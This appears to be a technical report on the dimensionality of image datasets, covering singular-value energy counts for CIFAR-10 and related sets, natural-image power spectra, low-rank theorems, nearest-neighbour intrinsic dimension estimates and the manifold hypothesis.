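A data matrix with N rows has at most N nonzero singular values. Any 500 CIFAR-10 photographs therefore have all their energy in at most 500 directions, which is 16% of d, and the same is true of any 500 same-sized frames of television static. Centring the data lowers the maximum to N − 1.

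The percentage can be misleading when there are few images. For Gaussian noise, k95 is about 92% of d with 50,000 images but about 27% with 1,000. The drop comes only from having fewer images. Dividing k95 by the smaller of N and d, instead of by d, brings the two results closer but does not make them equal.

*Dataset Augmentation and Dimensionality Reduction of Pinna-Related Transfer Functions* (2020), which studies how the shape of the outer ear filters sound, gives a real example from sound recordings. Its original dataset allows at most 118 components, and reaching 99% of the variance takes 112 of them. In a much larger artificial dataset, it takes 866 of 1,004. Because the first count was close to its maximum, it could only be a lower limit on the number of directions that such data need. The paper gives the larger dataset's greater variety as a reason for its higher count, so the comparison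 does not isolate the effect of sample size.

Alsallakh and colleagues report that recommendations for the number of images per dimension range from 1 to 100. For their ImageNet analysis, they shrank the images to 40 × 40 pixels to get about 10. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give 16 per dimension, and the 100,000 of Tiny ImageNet give 8. There are 128 BSD patches per dimension, but that overstates the amount of data, because many of them probably overlap.

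A simple check is to repeat the calculation on a random half of the images. If the number of directions rises noticeably when the other half is added, the dataset is too small to give a stable answer.

### Scaling, whitening and resolution

Dividing every pixel value by 255 does not change the percentages, because the constant cancels. Scaling the three colour channels separately does change them, but only slightly for CIFAR-10, because red, green and blue already hold similar shares of the variance (about 32%, 31% and 36%). Dividing each channel by its standard deviation makes these shares equal.

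Subtracting one mean per channel is close to centring but not identical, because it leaves in the differences between pixels of the average image. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* prepares images for its networks this way. Standardising each pixel separately can matter more. In MNIST, pixels near the border are almost always black, and dividing them by their tiny standard deviations would give rare stray marks as much weight as the strokes in the middle.

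Whitening goes further and rescales the data along each singular direction until all directions have equal variance. After whitening, k95 is therefore 95% of the number of directions, whatever the original images looked like.

Enlarging images can lower the percentage without changing the number of directions. Suppose someone enlarges CIFAR-10 to 64 × 64 pixels by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block. Every squared singular value becomes four times as large, so the energy shares stay the same and k99 is still 230. But d rises to 12,288, so the published percentage would fall from 7.5% to 1.9%.

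Photographs made from larger originals contain new detail at higher resolution. Tiny ImageNet has four times as many pixels per image as CINIC-10, and it needs about three and a half times as many directions to hold 99% of the energy and about six times as many to hold 95%. The two datasets contain different classes, so resolution is probably not the only cause.

### One number instead of a threshold

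Several measures summarise a whole spectrum without a threshold. Let pᵢ be the share of energy on direction i, so the pᵢ add up to 1.

- The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the top direction, or 1/p₁.
- The participation ratio is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), which is also the square of the total energy divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values.
- The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

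The stable rank, the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank all equal 1 when one direction holds all the energy, and all equal d when the energy spreads evenly over d directions. In between, they can differ widely. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the entropy-based rank, because the participation ratio gives more weight to weak directions than the stable rank does, and the entropy-based rank gives them more still.

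Take an invented dataset in which one direction holds 80% of the energy and 200 others hold 0.1% each. Suppose that centring removes 75 of the 80 points on the top direction and leaves the rest alone:

| Measure | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 1.6 | 23 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 4.8 | 114 |
| k95 | 151 | 189 |

Before centring, the three summaries give between one and five directions, although it takes 151 to hold 95% of the dataset's energy. In this example, the average image also affects them much more than it affects k95. For CIFAR-10 without centring, the top direction holds at least 78% of the energy, so the stable rank is at most 1.28 and mostly measures brightness.

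Squaring matters here too. Some authors compute the entropy from the unsquared singular values, each divided by their sum. In the invented dataset, this changes the uncentred result from 4.8 to about 150.

### What to state with the figure

Anyone who publishes such a percentage should give the number of images, the number of pixel values per image and the number of directions, because a count given only as a percentage of the pixel values per image hides changes in resolution. They should say whether they subtracted a full average image, one average per channel or nothing. They should also say whether the threshold applies to squared singular values, and list any resizing, scaling or whitening. The number of directions needed for a random matrix of the same shape shows how much of the concentration comes from the sample size.

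The most useful addition to a reported percentage is the average image's share of the energy, because readers can use it to convert between energy and variance as above. For CIFAR-10, a complete statement might read: "In the uncentred 50,000 × 3,072 matrix of training images, 230 directions hold 99% of the sum of squares, and the average image accounts for about 78% of it."

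## Why do natural images have so few dominant directions?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs differ mostly in broad, smooth patterns of light and dark. A small image has room for only a few such patterns, and these become the dominant directions. But the textbook rate at which energy falls from broad patterns to fine ones is too slow to explain why CIFAR-10 has so few dominant directions. Brightness, colour and a faster fall in energy probably explain the rest.

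### Neighbouring pixels

Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, photographed woodland in New Jersey and measured how well a pixel's neighbours predict it, using the logarithm of light intensity. Predicting a pixel from only the one above or below it leaves a typical error of nearly 70% of the normal pixel variation. Using all eight neighbours lowers the error to about 50%, and adding the next ring of pixels lowers it to 45%. If pixels were independent, the error would be 100%.

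An error of 70% means a correlation of about 0.7. Two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.7 have the covariance matrix [1 0.7; 0.7 1], whose eigenvalues are 1.7 and 0.3. The first direction adds the two pixels, giving their shared brightness, and holds 85% of the total variance. The second subtracts one pixel from the other and holds the remaining 15%.

### From correlation to sine waves

The same thing happens with thousands of pixels. The covariance matrix of a dataset has one entry for each pair of pixels, and its eigenvectors are the singular vectors of the centred data matrix. Suppose the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them, not on where they are in the picture. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, give a short proof that sine waves are then eigenvectors. For one row of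 pixels, with covariance c(z) at distance z, multiplying a wave of frequency ω by the covariance matrix gives

Σₓ c(x − x′) sin(ωx + φ) = [Σ_z c(z) cos ωz] · sin(ωx′ + φ)

This follows from substituting z = x − x′ and expanding the sine of the sum. The expansion also produces a term with Σ c(z) sin ωz, which is zero because c(z) = c(−z) while the sine changes sign. The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. That number is the power at frequency ω, and the powers at all frequencies make up the power spectrum. The squared singular values of the centred matrix are therefore the values of the power spectrum, multiplied by the number of images and sorted.

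For example, if the correlation between neighbouring pixels is 0.7 and is multiplied by 0.7 with each extra pixel of distance, the slowest wave has 32 times as much power as the fastest.

The proof is exact only for a picture without edges, because in a real one the sum over distances stops at the border. Photographs also don't have the same statistics everywhere. Still, when Ramesh and colleagues matched each principal direction of CIFAR-10 to its closest frequency, the strong directions matched low frequencies and the weak ones matched high frequencies. They also found that different random subsets of 5,000 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images give similar directions, especially the strong ones.

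The leading directions of the cropped ImageNet photographs described earlier also largely fit the theory. They include a uniform image, a top-to-bottom contrast and a left-to-right contrast, which are the patterns that vary most slowly across an image. Two features depart from the theory. The top-to-bottom pattern is stronger than the left-to-right one, probably because skies are bright and above the ground. The contrast between object and background is also strong, probably because each crop centres on an object.

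Olshausen and Field (1996) show the principal components of 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes. These components are spread across the patch, as one would expect of waves.

### The power spectrum of natural scenes

For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (1987), Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece that had no buildings or roads. After correcting for lens blur, Field found that power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of cycles across the picture. According to Ruderman, a 1957 paper on television signals was the first to report such a power law.

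Field explains the exponent of 2 by scale invariance. Walking away from a scene shifts its detail to higher frequencies. For images to have the same statistics at every viewing distance, each octave (a doubling of frequency, such as from 2 to 4 cycles) must hold the same energy. In two dimensions, the number of waves near frequency f is proportional to f, so the energy between f and 2f is the integral of power times 2πf. This integral is the same for every f only if power is proportional to 1/f².

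However, the exponent varies. It is 1.81 for Ruderman's woodland pictures, measured over frequencies that span a factor of about 300, and about 2.3 for beach pictures. In *Natural image statistics and visual processing* (1998), van der Schaaf studied a larger set of images and found that both the total power and how quickly it falls with frequency differ considerably from one image to the next. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001) reports exponents from 1.5 to 3, with a mean near 2.

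That paper derives the range from the way objects hide one another. A single region of constant brightness has flat power at wavelengths much longer than the region, and its power falls as 1/f³ at much shorter wavelengths. A photograph contains many regions, and its exponent at each frequency is a weighted average of theirs.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

Take a 32 × 32 grey image whose power falls as 1/f^α between 1 cycle per image and 16, the highest frequency that 32 pixels can show along a row. About πf² waves have a frequency below f, so there are about 801 waves in this range. (The other directions are mostly fast diagonal waves, which this calculation leaves out.)

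With α = 2, the energy up to frequency F is proportional to ln F. The four octaves from 1 to 16 hold a quarter of the energy each, but the last octave contains three quarters of the waves. Reaching 95% of the energy means going up to F = 16^0.95, or 13.9 cycles, and the share of waves needed is

(13.9² − 1) / (16² − 1) ≈ 76%

With α = 3, the energy up to frequency F is proportional to 1 − 1/F, so 95% of the energy lies below F = 9.1, in about 32% of the waves. Reaching 99% of the energy takes 95% of the waves with α = 2 and 76% with α = 3.

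In CIFAR-10, 0.8% of the directions hold 95% of the energy. Even an exponent of 3, the top of the reported range, is far from enough to explain this by itself.

### Brightness, colour and a steeper spectrum

The calculation leaves out the average image, which holds about 78% of the energy of CIFAR-10 in about one direction. It also leaves out differences in overall brightness between images. In the ImageNet crops, the direction that separates dark from bright images holds 24% of the variance.

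Correlation between colour channels also concentrates the variance. Ruderman cites a finding that natural scenes produce highly correlated responses in the eye's three types of colour receptor. If each pair of colour channels has a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible, grey patterns hold 93% of the variance and two kinds of colour contrast hold 3.3% each. Most of the 3,072 directions therefore hold very little variance.

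Adding all this to the calculation, with the same power law for grey and colour patterns, gives these counts out of 3,072:

| | 95% of energy | 99% of energy | 99.9% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 197 | 765 | 1,777 |
| α = 3 | 35 | 343 | 1,091 |
| α = 3.3 | 23 | 219 | 970 |
| CIFAR-10, measured | 25 | 230 | 922 |

With α = 2, brightness and colour reduce the share of directions needed to hold 95% of the variation from 76% to about 6%. Reaching 0.8% also requires a steeper spectrum.

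The version with α = 3.3 puts 72% of the variance in the first 16 directions and 98% in the first 512, which agrees with the shares in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. It also puts 90% of the energy in the first five directions. Ramesh and colleagues also report 90% for five directions but call it explained variance. Five directions can't hold 90% of the variance if 16 hold only 72%, so their figure probably comes from uncentred data, although they describe centring as part of their method.

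This fit shows that the ingredients are sufficient, but it doesn't establish that the exponent is 3.3. That value was chosen to match the counts, the brightness share comes from a different dataset, and the colour correlation is a guess. There is also some evidence against 3.3. The wave with frequency f is roughly number πf² in order of strength, so if power falls as 1/f^α, the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α/2). *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* found no real dataset whose eigenvalues fall faster than i^(−1.5), which corresponds to α = 3. Measuring the power spectrum of CIFAR-10 directly would settle the question.

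An exponent near 3 is plausible for these pictures because a CIFAR-10 photograph often consists of one large object against a background. Most waves between 1 and 16 cycles are shorter than the object and the background, and *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* predicts a fall of 1/f³ for waves that short.

Shrinking the photographs probably explains only a small part of the rise in the exponent α. If natural scenes look statistically the same at every scale, shrinking them should not change α. Ruderman tested this by averaging blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, and the distribution of contrasts kept the same shape. Averaging does blur the picture a little, which cuts the power of the highest-frequency waves along a row to about 41%. That could account for a rise in α from 3 to 3.3, which takes a cut to 44%, but not for a rise from 2 to 3, which takes a cut to about 6%.

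No single exponent fits CINIC-10. If its average image holds the same share of energy as CIFAR-10's, the 31 directions it needs for 95% suggest an exponent slightly above 3, but the 707 it needs for 99% suggest one slightly above 2. Its spectrum therefore starts steep and then flattens, which would happen if the method that shrank the ImageNet pictures kept more fine detail, or folded detail too fine for 32 pixels into the picture as false patterns.

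### Larger images and small patches

What happens to the percentages at higher resolution depends on the exponent. This table gives the share of waves needed for a grey image with no average image or brightness differences:

| Image width | α = 2, 95% | α = 2, 99% | α = 3, 95% | α = 3, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 76% | 95% | 32% | 76% |
| 64 pixels | 71% | 93% | 15% | 58% |
| 224 pixels | 62% | 91% | 2.3% | 22% |

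With α = 2, every doubling of the image width adds an octave with as much energy as each of the others, so the share of directions needed for 95% of the energy hardly falls. With α = 3, each new octave holds less energy than the last, so the number of directions needed never exceeds about 1,260 and their share tends to zero as the image grows. Real photographs must eventually behave this way whatever their exponent, because a lens can only resolve so much detail.

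Tiny ImageNet images are twice as wide as CINIC-10 images, but the share of directions needed for 99% of the energy is only slightly lower, at 20% compared with 23% for CINIC-10. The fine detail in the ImageNet photographs must therefore still hold a fair amount of energy at 64 pixels.

Small patches cut from large photographs need few directions for a different reason. A 40-pixel patch covers about a twelfth of the width of a 481-pixel photograph, so a wave with fewer than 12 cycles across the photograph completes less than one cycle in the patch. There it looks mostly like a change in brightness or a gentle gradient. These slow waves hold about 45% of the photograph's variance if α = 2 and 92% if α = 3. One or two directions hold 95% of the energy of the BSD patches, which therefore also suggests an exponent well above 2, unless the average patch holds nearly all the energy.

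### A general theorem about smooth data

Approximately low-rank matrices also occur in film ratings, medical records and genetics, which have no neighbouring pixels. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why Are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, offer a general explanation. They assume that row i has a hidden list of numbers aᵢ, column j has a hidden list bⱼ, and the entry in row i and column j is f(aᵢ, bⱼ) for some function f. For film ratings, the lists could describe a viewer's tastes and a film's qualities. They also assume that the hidden lists are bounded and that f is very smooth, meaning that its derivatives of order s are at most C·Mˢ times the largest value of f, for some constants C and M.

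Their theorem says that for any ε between 0 and 1, and any m × n matrix generated this way, there is a matrix of rank at most

r = ⌈8 log(m + n + 1) · (1 + 2(C_u + C_v + 1)/ε)²⌉

that differs from the original in every entry by at most ε times the largest value of f. The constants C_u and C_v depend on f and on the hidden lists, but not on m or n. The rank therefore grows only with the logarithm of the size of the matrix.

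The proof first uses a Taylor expansion of f to write each entry as the inner product of two vectors, which may have extremely many dimensions. It then uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that a projection onto far fewer dimensions can approximately preserve all these inner products.

"Approximately" here means that the largest error in any entry is small, but the share of energy lost can still be large. For a million of the white-dot pictures from the start of this report, each with a million pixels, a related theorem in the same paper gives a matrix of rank about 104,000 that is within 0.1 of every pixel. But the dots spread their energy evenly over a million directions, so even the best matrix of that rank misses about 90% of the energy.

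In *When big data actually are low-rank*, Budzinskiy (2024) accepts the proof but rejects Udell and Townsend's conclusion that the bound does not depend on p, the length of the hidden lists. In their proof, C_u and C_v grow at least as fast as pᵖ, which is already ten billion when p = 10. Budzinskiy reduces this to exponential growth, so the bound still depends on p, and shows that in many cases the Taylor expansion alone gives a better bound at every matrix size.

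Udell and Townsend also ran an experiment with 1,000 hidden numbers per row and column, and the rank grew slowly. Budzinskiy attributes this to the function they used, which depended only on the inner product of the two lists. For functions of the inner product or the distance, and for one family of kernels, Budzinskiy proves a logarithmic bound that does not depend on p. This bound can still be large. When the entries are plain inner products of long lists and ε is 0.1, it is 21,713 for a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns, and it is uninformative for matrices with fewer than about 19,000 rows and columns.

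Udell and Townsend's theorem gives no useful bound for CIFAR-10. Even if C_u and C_v were zero, an error of 0.1 per entry would give a bound of about 38,000 directions, and the data matrix has only 3,072 columns. The power spectrum is a better explanation for images. It accounts for the energy shares that Zeno and colleagues measured, and it correctly predicts that the leading directions are slow waves.

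Both explanations involve smoothness. In a photograph, the hidden list for a column could be just the pixel's position and colour. If brightness changed smoothly with position, a Taylor expansion would need few terms, and the power spectrum would fall steeply. Edges break this smoothness. Udell and Townsend extend their theorem to functions that are smooth in pieces, but each piece has to be a block of rows and columns, and edges are in different places in different photographs. The power-spectrum explanation allows for edges, because the spectrum of sharp-edged regions still falls as 1/f³.

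## Does low rank show that images lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

Low rank does not show that images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because a dataset can be approximately low rank without lying on any low-dimensional surface. A dataset can also lie on a curve and still have full rank. Low rank does show that the images lie near a flat subspace, which is a weak form of the manifold hypothesis. Methods that allow for curvature estimate the dimension of common image datasets at between 7 and 50, but a cloud of points with no manifold structure can produce similar estimates. Other methods give better evidence of structure beyond the singular values, and they suggest that the dimension differs greatly from one image to the next.

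### Two datasets with the same k99

If the single white pixel described earlier lies on a ring of 3,072 pixels, one number, its position, describes each picture. Yet the singular values are again all equal, and k99 is 3,042.

Replacing the white pixel with a soft spot, whose brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, lowers k99 to 60. Because a ring has no edges, the singular vectors are exactly sine waves, and the squared singular values are proportional to the spot's power at each frequency. A single white pixel has equal power at every frequency, while a wide spot has almost none at high frequencies. For a spot with standard deviation s on a ring of n pixels, k99 is about 0.58n/s, provided the spot is wider than a pixel or so. k99 therefore depends on the spot's width relative to the length of its path, even though the pictures form a one-dimensional family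 at every width.

The opposite case is a cloud of random points in 3,072 dimensions, where each point's coordinate along the i-th perpendicular direction is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/i². The variances add up to about 1.645, and the first 60 directions hold 99% of that, so k99 is 60 again. But the cloud has some width in every direction, so a random point has zero chance of landing exactly on any given smooth surface of lower dimension.

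So a k99 of 60 is compatible with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and with one of 3,072.

### What low rank does show

CIFAR-10's k99 of 230 means that the photographs lie close to a flat 230-dimensional subspace. A flat subspace is a manifold, so in this sense they do lie near one. The singular values do not show whether the photographs also lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension inside that subspace.

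For any image dataset, one can generate random Gaussian images with the same average image and the same covariance between pixels. With enough images, the two sets have the same singular values, up to scale, and therefore the same k95 and k99. But the Gaussian images do not lie on a curved surface, and those matched to photographs look like smoke. Since singular values alone cannot distinguish the two sets, evidence for a curved manifold has to come from measurements that give different results for photographs and for the matching Gaussian images.

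Even a good fit to a curved surface would not prove that images lie on a manifold. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, studies what we can conclude from noisy measurements without assuming a manifold in advance. Choi's method proposes a smooth surface, verifies its geometry, and bounds its distance from the true set of points at a stated confidence level. The true set may have branches or a solid interior and still lie within that distance, so the method shows only that the set is close to a smooth surface.

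Choi's guarantee also requires at least two independent noisy measurements of every point, but image collections normally contain one exposure of each scene. It assumes a lower limit on how much probability surrounds each point, which finite data cannot verify. Without that assumption, the method can only bound the share of the data that lies farther than some distance from the surface.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

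The most common way to estimate dimension while allowing for curvature is to count neighbours. On a line, doubling the distance from a data point doubles the number of other points within that distance. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵐ. The same rule holds on a curved surface at distances short enough for the surface to look flat.

Levina and Bickel turned this rule into an estimator in 2004. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give a short derivation. Let Tⱼ be the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and suppose the points near x lie evenly over an m-dimensional surface. Each of the k − 1 neighbours closer than Tₖ then lies within a fraction u of that distance with probability uᵐ, independently of the others. The probability density of u is m·uᵐ⁻¹, so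 the log-likelihood of the observed distances is, up to a constant,

(k − 1) ln m + (m − 1) Σ ln(Tⱼ/Tₖ)

where the sum runs over j = 1, …, k − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m̂ = 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]

For example, if the three nearest neighbours are at distances 8, 9 and 10, the logarithms of 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.164, and its reciprocal gives an estimated dimension of 6.1. If the distances are 9.7, 9.9 and 10, the estimate is 49. In high dimensions all the neighbours are almost equally far away, so small errors in the distances change the estimate a great deal.

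A single image gives a very noisy estimate, so researchers pool the whole dataset. Averaging the raw estimates gives too high a result, twice the true dimension when k = 3, even if every assumption holds. MacKay and Ghahramani therefore suggested averaging the reciprocals 1/m̂ and inverting that average. Each logarithm has a mean of exactly 1/m under the assumptions, so their method should give the same answer for every k.

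### Figures for common datasets

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied the pooled estimator to seven datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CelebA (celebrity faces), MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes).

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
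| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

These estimates are far below the counts of singular vectors. CIFAR-10 needs 230 directions for 99% of its energy, about nine times its highest estimate here. It needs only 25 directions for 95% (its k95), which is close to the estimate, but this is a coincidence because the average image accounts for most of that 95%.

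The two methods also rank datasets differently. Xu and colleagues found that a class of MNIST digits usually needs more linear directions than a CIFAR-10 class, whereas Pope and colleagues' neighbour estimate put the dimension of MNIST well below that of CIFAR-10. The neighbour estimate gives the more sensible order here, because shifts in pen strokes can be described with few coordinates even though they span many linear directions.

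The published estimates roughly double between k = 3 and k = 20, although the formula should give the same answer for every k. The code probably averaged the reciprocals of the raw estimates but also replaced k − 1 with k − 2, which corrects bias only when the raw estimates themselves are averaged. This would make every figure too small by a factor of (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 1/2 for k = 3 and 18/19 for k = 20. Undoing it gives 26, 28, 28 and 27 for CIFAR-10, 14, 15, 14 and 14 for MNIST, and 52, 51, 48 and 45 for ImageNet. The formula printed by Pope and colleagues has k − 1, so this explanation is inferred from the numbers alone, but it fits the CIFAR-10 and MNIST figures closely.

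### Checking against images of known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial images from BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. If they fix all but a few of these inputs at zero, the pictures' intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the number of free inputs, because a network of this type cannot raise the dimension of its input.

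With ten free inputs, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled around 10. For some other subjects, such as coffee, they stayed below 10. A wider test used 10,000 basenji pictures for each number of free inputs. The last column of this table multiplies the published estimates by (k − 1)/(k − 2), for all values of k from 3 to 25:

| Free inputs | Published, k = 3 | Published, k = 20 | Rescaled, all k |
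|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2–2.3 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 12.2–12.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 20–21 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 | 29–32 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 | 33–40 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 32–40 |

The rescaled estimates for eight inputs barely depend on k, which supports the explanation above. They are also too high, since eight inputs cannot produce a twelve-dimensional set. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that large values of k can give overestimates.

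The more serious problem is that the estimates hardly change between 64 and 128 free inputs, so the method cannot tell these cases apart with 10,000 pictures. ImageNet's estimate is higher than any in this table, so its true dimension could be 64, 128 or far more.

Another test by Pope and colleagues shows how large the underestimate can become. They added random noise, drawn uniformly from a cube with a chosen number of dimensions, to each CIFAR-10 photograph, so the noisy dataset must have at least as many dimensions as the cube. At k = 5, the estimate was 27.6 with a 256-dimensional cube and 196.6 with a 2,560-dimensional cube. The estimate was higher for the larger cube, as it should be, but it was too low by a factor of 13. Pope and colleagues expected this, because differences between photographs can still dominate the distances and because the sample was too small.

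More images help so little because, in m dimensions, the distance to the nearest of n points shrinks only as n^(−1/m). If CIFAR-10 were 26-dimensional, a photograph's nearest neighbour among 50,000 would be at roughly two thirds of the radius of the whole dataset, so the neighbourhood would not be small. Halving that distance would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many photographs.

Different estimators can give very different dimensions for the same images. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 from their own method at k = 5, but 96, 11 and 7 from three alternatives. They set the alternatives aside partly because these failed the test with ten free inputs, which is a good reason, and partly because some results contradicted intuition, which is a weaker one. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* tested eight methods on the 698 pictures of a sculpted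 face, a dataset whose dimension should be 3. Six gave results between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two gave 10.1 and 25.7. For 6,742 MNIST pictures of the digit 1, the results ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

### A cloud that gives the same answer

The Gaussian twin is a harder test for neighbour estimates than the generated pictures. Suppose the variances of a Gaussian cloud fall as i^(−β). From the known behaviour of the probability that two random points are close together, the neighbour formula applied to n points should give roughly

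m̂ ≈ 2 ln(n/k) / (β − 1)

however many dimensions the cloud fills, as long as there are enough of them. The estimate counts mainly the directions in which the cloud is wide compared with the distance between neighbours. Adding points brings the neighbours closer and exposes more directions, but only slowly.

With 50,000 points and k = 10, the cloud with variances 1/i² should give a dimension estimate of about 17, although its true dimension is 3,072. The power-spectrum model that best matched the energy shares of CIFAR-10 has variances that fall roughly as i^(−1.65), and a Gaussian cloud with that spectrum should give about 26. Pope and colleagues report 25 for the real photographs at the same k, or 28 after rescaling.

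The agreement is partly luck, because the formula is rough and the exponent came from a fit. But it means the spectrum alone could produce an estimate of about 26 for CIFAR-10, so that estimate is not good evidence for a curved manifold. A quick experiment could check this by running the same estimator on CIFAR-10 and on 50,000 random images with the same covariance.

Schulte and Rügamer reach a related conclusion about the internal activity of neural networks. Their simulations show that the underestimate grows sharply with the true dimension. Many researchers reply that only comparisons matter, because a consistent bias would cancel out. *3L-D*, for example, compares estimates across lighting levels and does not rely on the estimates' absolute values.

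Schulte and Rügamer show that comparing dimension estimates can also mislead. Almost every neural network layer is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and they prove that such a function cannot raise the dimension of the data. Yet in image classifiers and language models, the estimated dimension usually rises through the early layers. The same happens when they estimate the dimension of one ImageNet class at a time. The bias in the estimates must therefore vary between layers, so a higher estimate need not mean a higher dimension.

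Schulte and Rügamer found that, across the layers, the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the eigenvalues, the measure of spread behind the entropy-based effective rank described earlier. The Gaussian calculation suggests the same for pixels, although their evidence concerns layers of trained networks and not raw images.

Comparisons between raw datasets may still be informative. In the generator test, the estimates rose as the number of free inputs increased to about 32, and adding more dimensions of noise to CIFAR-10 always raised the estimates.

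### One manifold or several?

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) doubt that a single manifold suits images, because drawing an 8 probably involves more choices than drawing a 1. They propose that a dataset is a union of separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class. Xu and colleagues also assume a union, but of flat subspaces rather than manifolds that can curve.

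Their test for separateness relies on a limitation of common image generators. A generator that applies a continuous function to one connected cloud of random inputs can only produce a connected set of images. If the real images form disconnected pieces, a separate generator for each piece should do better. Brown and colleagues trained one autoencoder-based generator on a whole dataset, and then one generator per class with the same total computing budget. As a control, they divided the images at random instead of by class. The table shows Fréchet inception distances, where lower is better:

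| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |

Separate generators for each class clearly help on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, generators for random groups of images do at least as well as generators for each class. On CIFAR-100, the class generators do much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class.

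Brown and colleagues call disconnected data the simplest explanation for the gains, but a generator for a single class has an easier task even if the classes touch, because images of one class resemble each other. The random-group control rules out the extra parameters as the cause, but it doesn't rule out this alternative. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that some classes may overlap, such as the 1s and 7s of MNIST.

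They also estimated the dimension of each class with the formula used by Pope and colleagues. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. To check that this was not chance, they repeated the estimates on 11 random subsets of each class, usually of 1,000 images, and the estimates varied much less between subsets than between classes. The classes therefore differ in whatever the formula measures. Given the Gaussian calculation, that could be the spectrum of each class rather than the dimension of a surface.

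One artificial experiment used 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers generated from 120 free inputs and another 64,000 generated from one. The estimated dimension was 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for both together. Averaging reciprocals pulls the estimate towards the simplest part of a dataset, so a single estimate for a varied collection gives little information about its most complex images.

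### What photographs have that the Gaussian twin lacks

Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues (2014), in *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images*, compared photographs with noise that has the same power spectrum, looking within single images rather than across a dataset. They applied two filters to a photograph, each sensitive to edges in a different direction, and measured how strongly the two responses were correlated in each small neighbourhood. Near a slanted edge, both filters respond together, so the pairs of responses lie close to a line and are nearly one-dimensional. In a neighbourhood without clear edges, the pairs form a round cloud.

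Many neighbourhoods of the photograph had strong correlations. The correlations were typically lower when Hénaff and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise that had the same spectrum. Scrambling the filters in a similar way also removed the effect. The spectrum alone therefore does not produce this local structure.

They then trained banks of 4 to 12 filters to make the responses in each neighbourhood as low-dimensional as possible. Most of the resulting filters were tuned to edges of different widths and directions. Next, they adjusted random noise until it had the same local covariances as a chosen photograph. The result was almost indistinguishable from the photograph, even though many pixel values differed. Discarding the weak directions in each neighbourhood removed noise and kept the edges. Strengthening the weak directions covered the image with artificial texture.

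Photographs have low-dimensional structure beyond what their singular values show. The main directions change from place to place within an image, as the edges do, so no single flat subspace can capture this structure. But these directions describe filter responses in small neighbourhoods, so they do not give a dimension for the set of whole photographs.

### A different dimension around each image

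Diffusion models offer a way to measure that dimension without counting neighbours. They contain a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. Add random noise of variance t to every pixel of an image x, and let x̂ be the best possible estimate of x. If the images near x form a flat m-dimensional surface, the best estimate removes all the noise that points away from the surface and keeps the noise along it. The squared error is then about t·m. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, accordingly define the effective dimension around x as

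d_eff(x, t) = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / t

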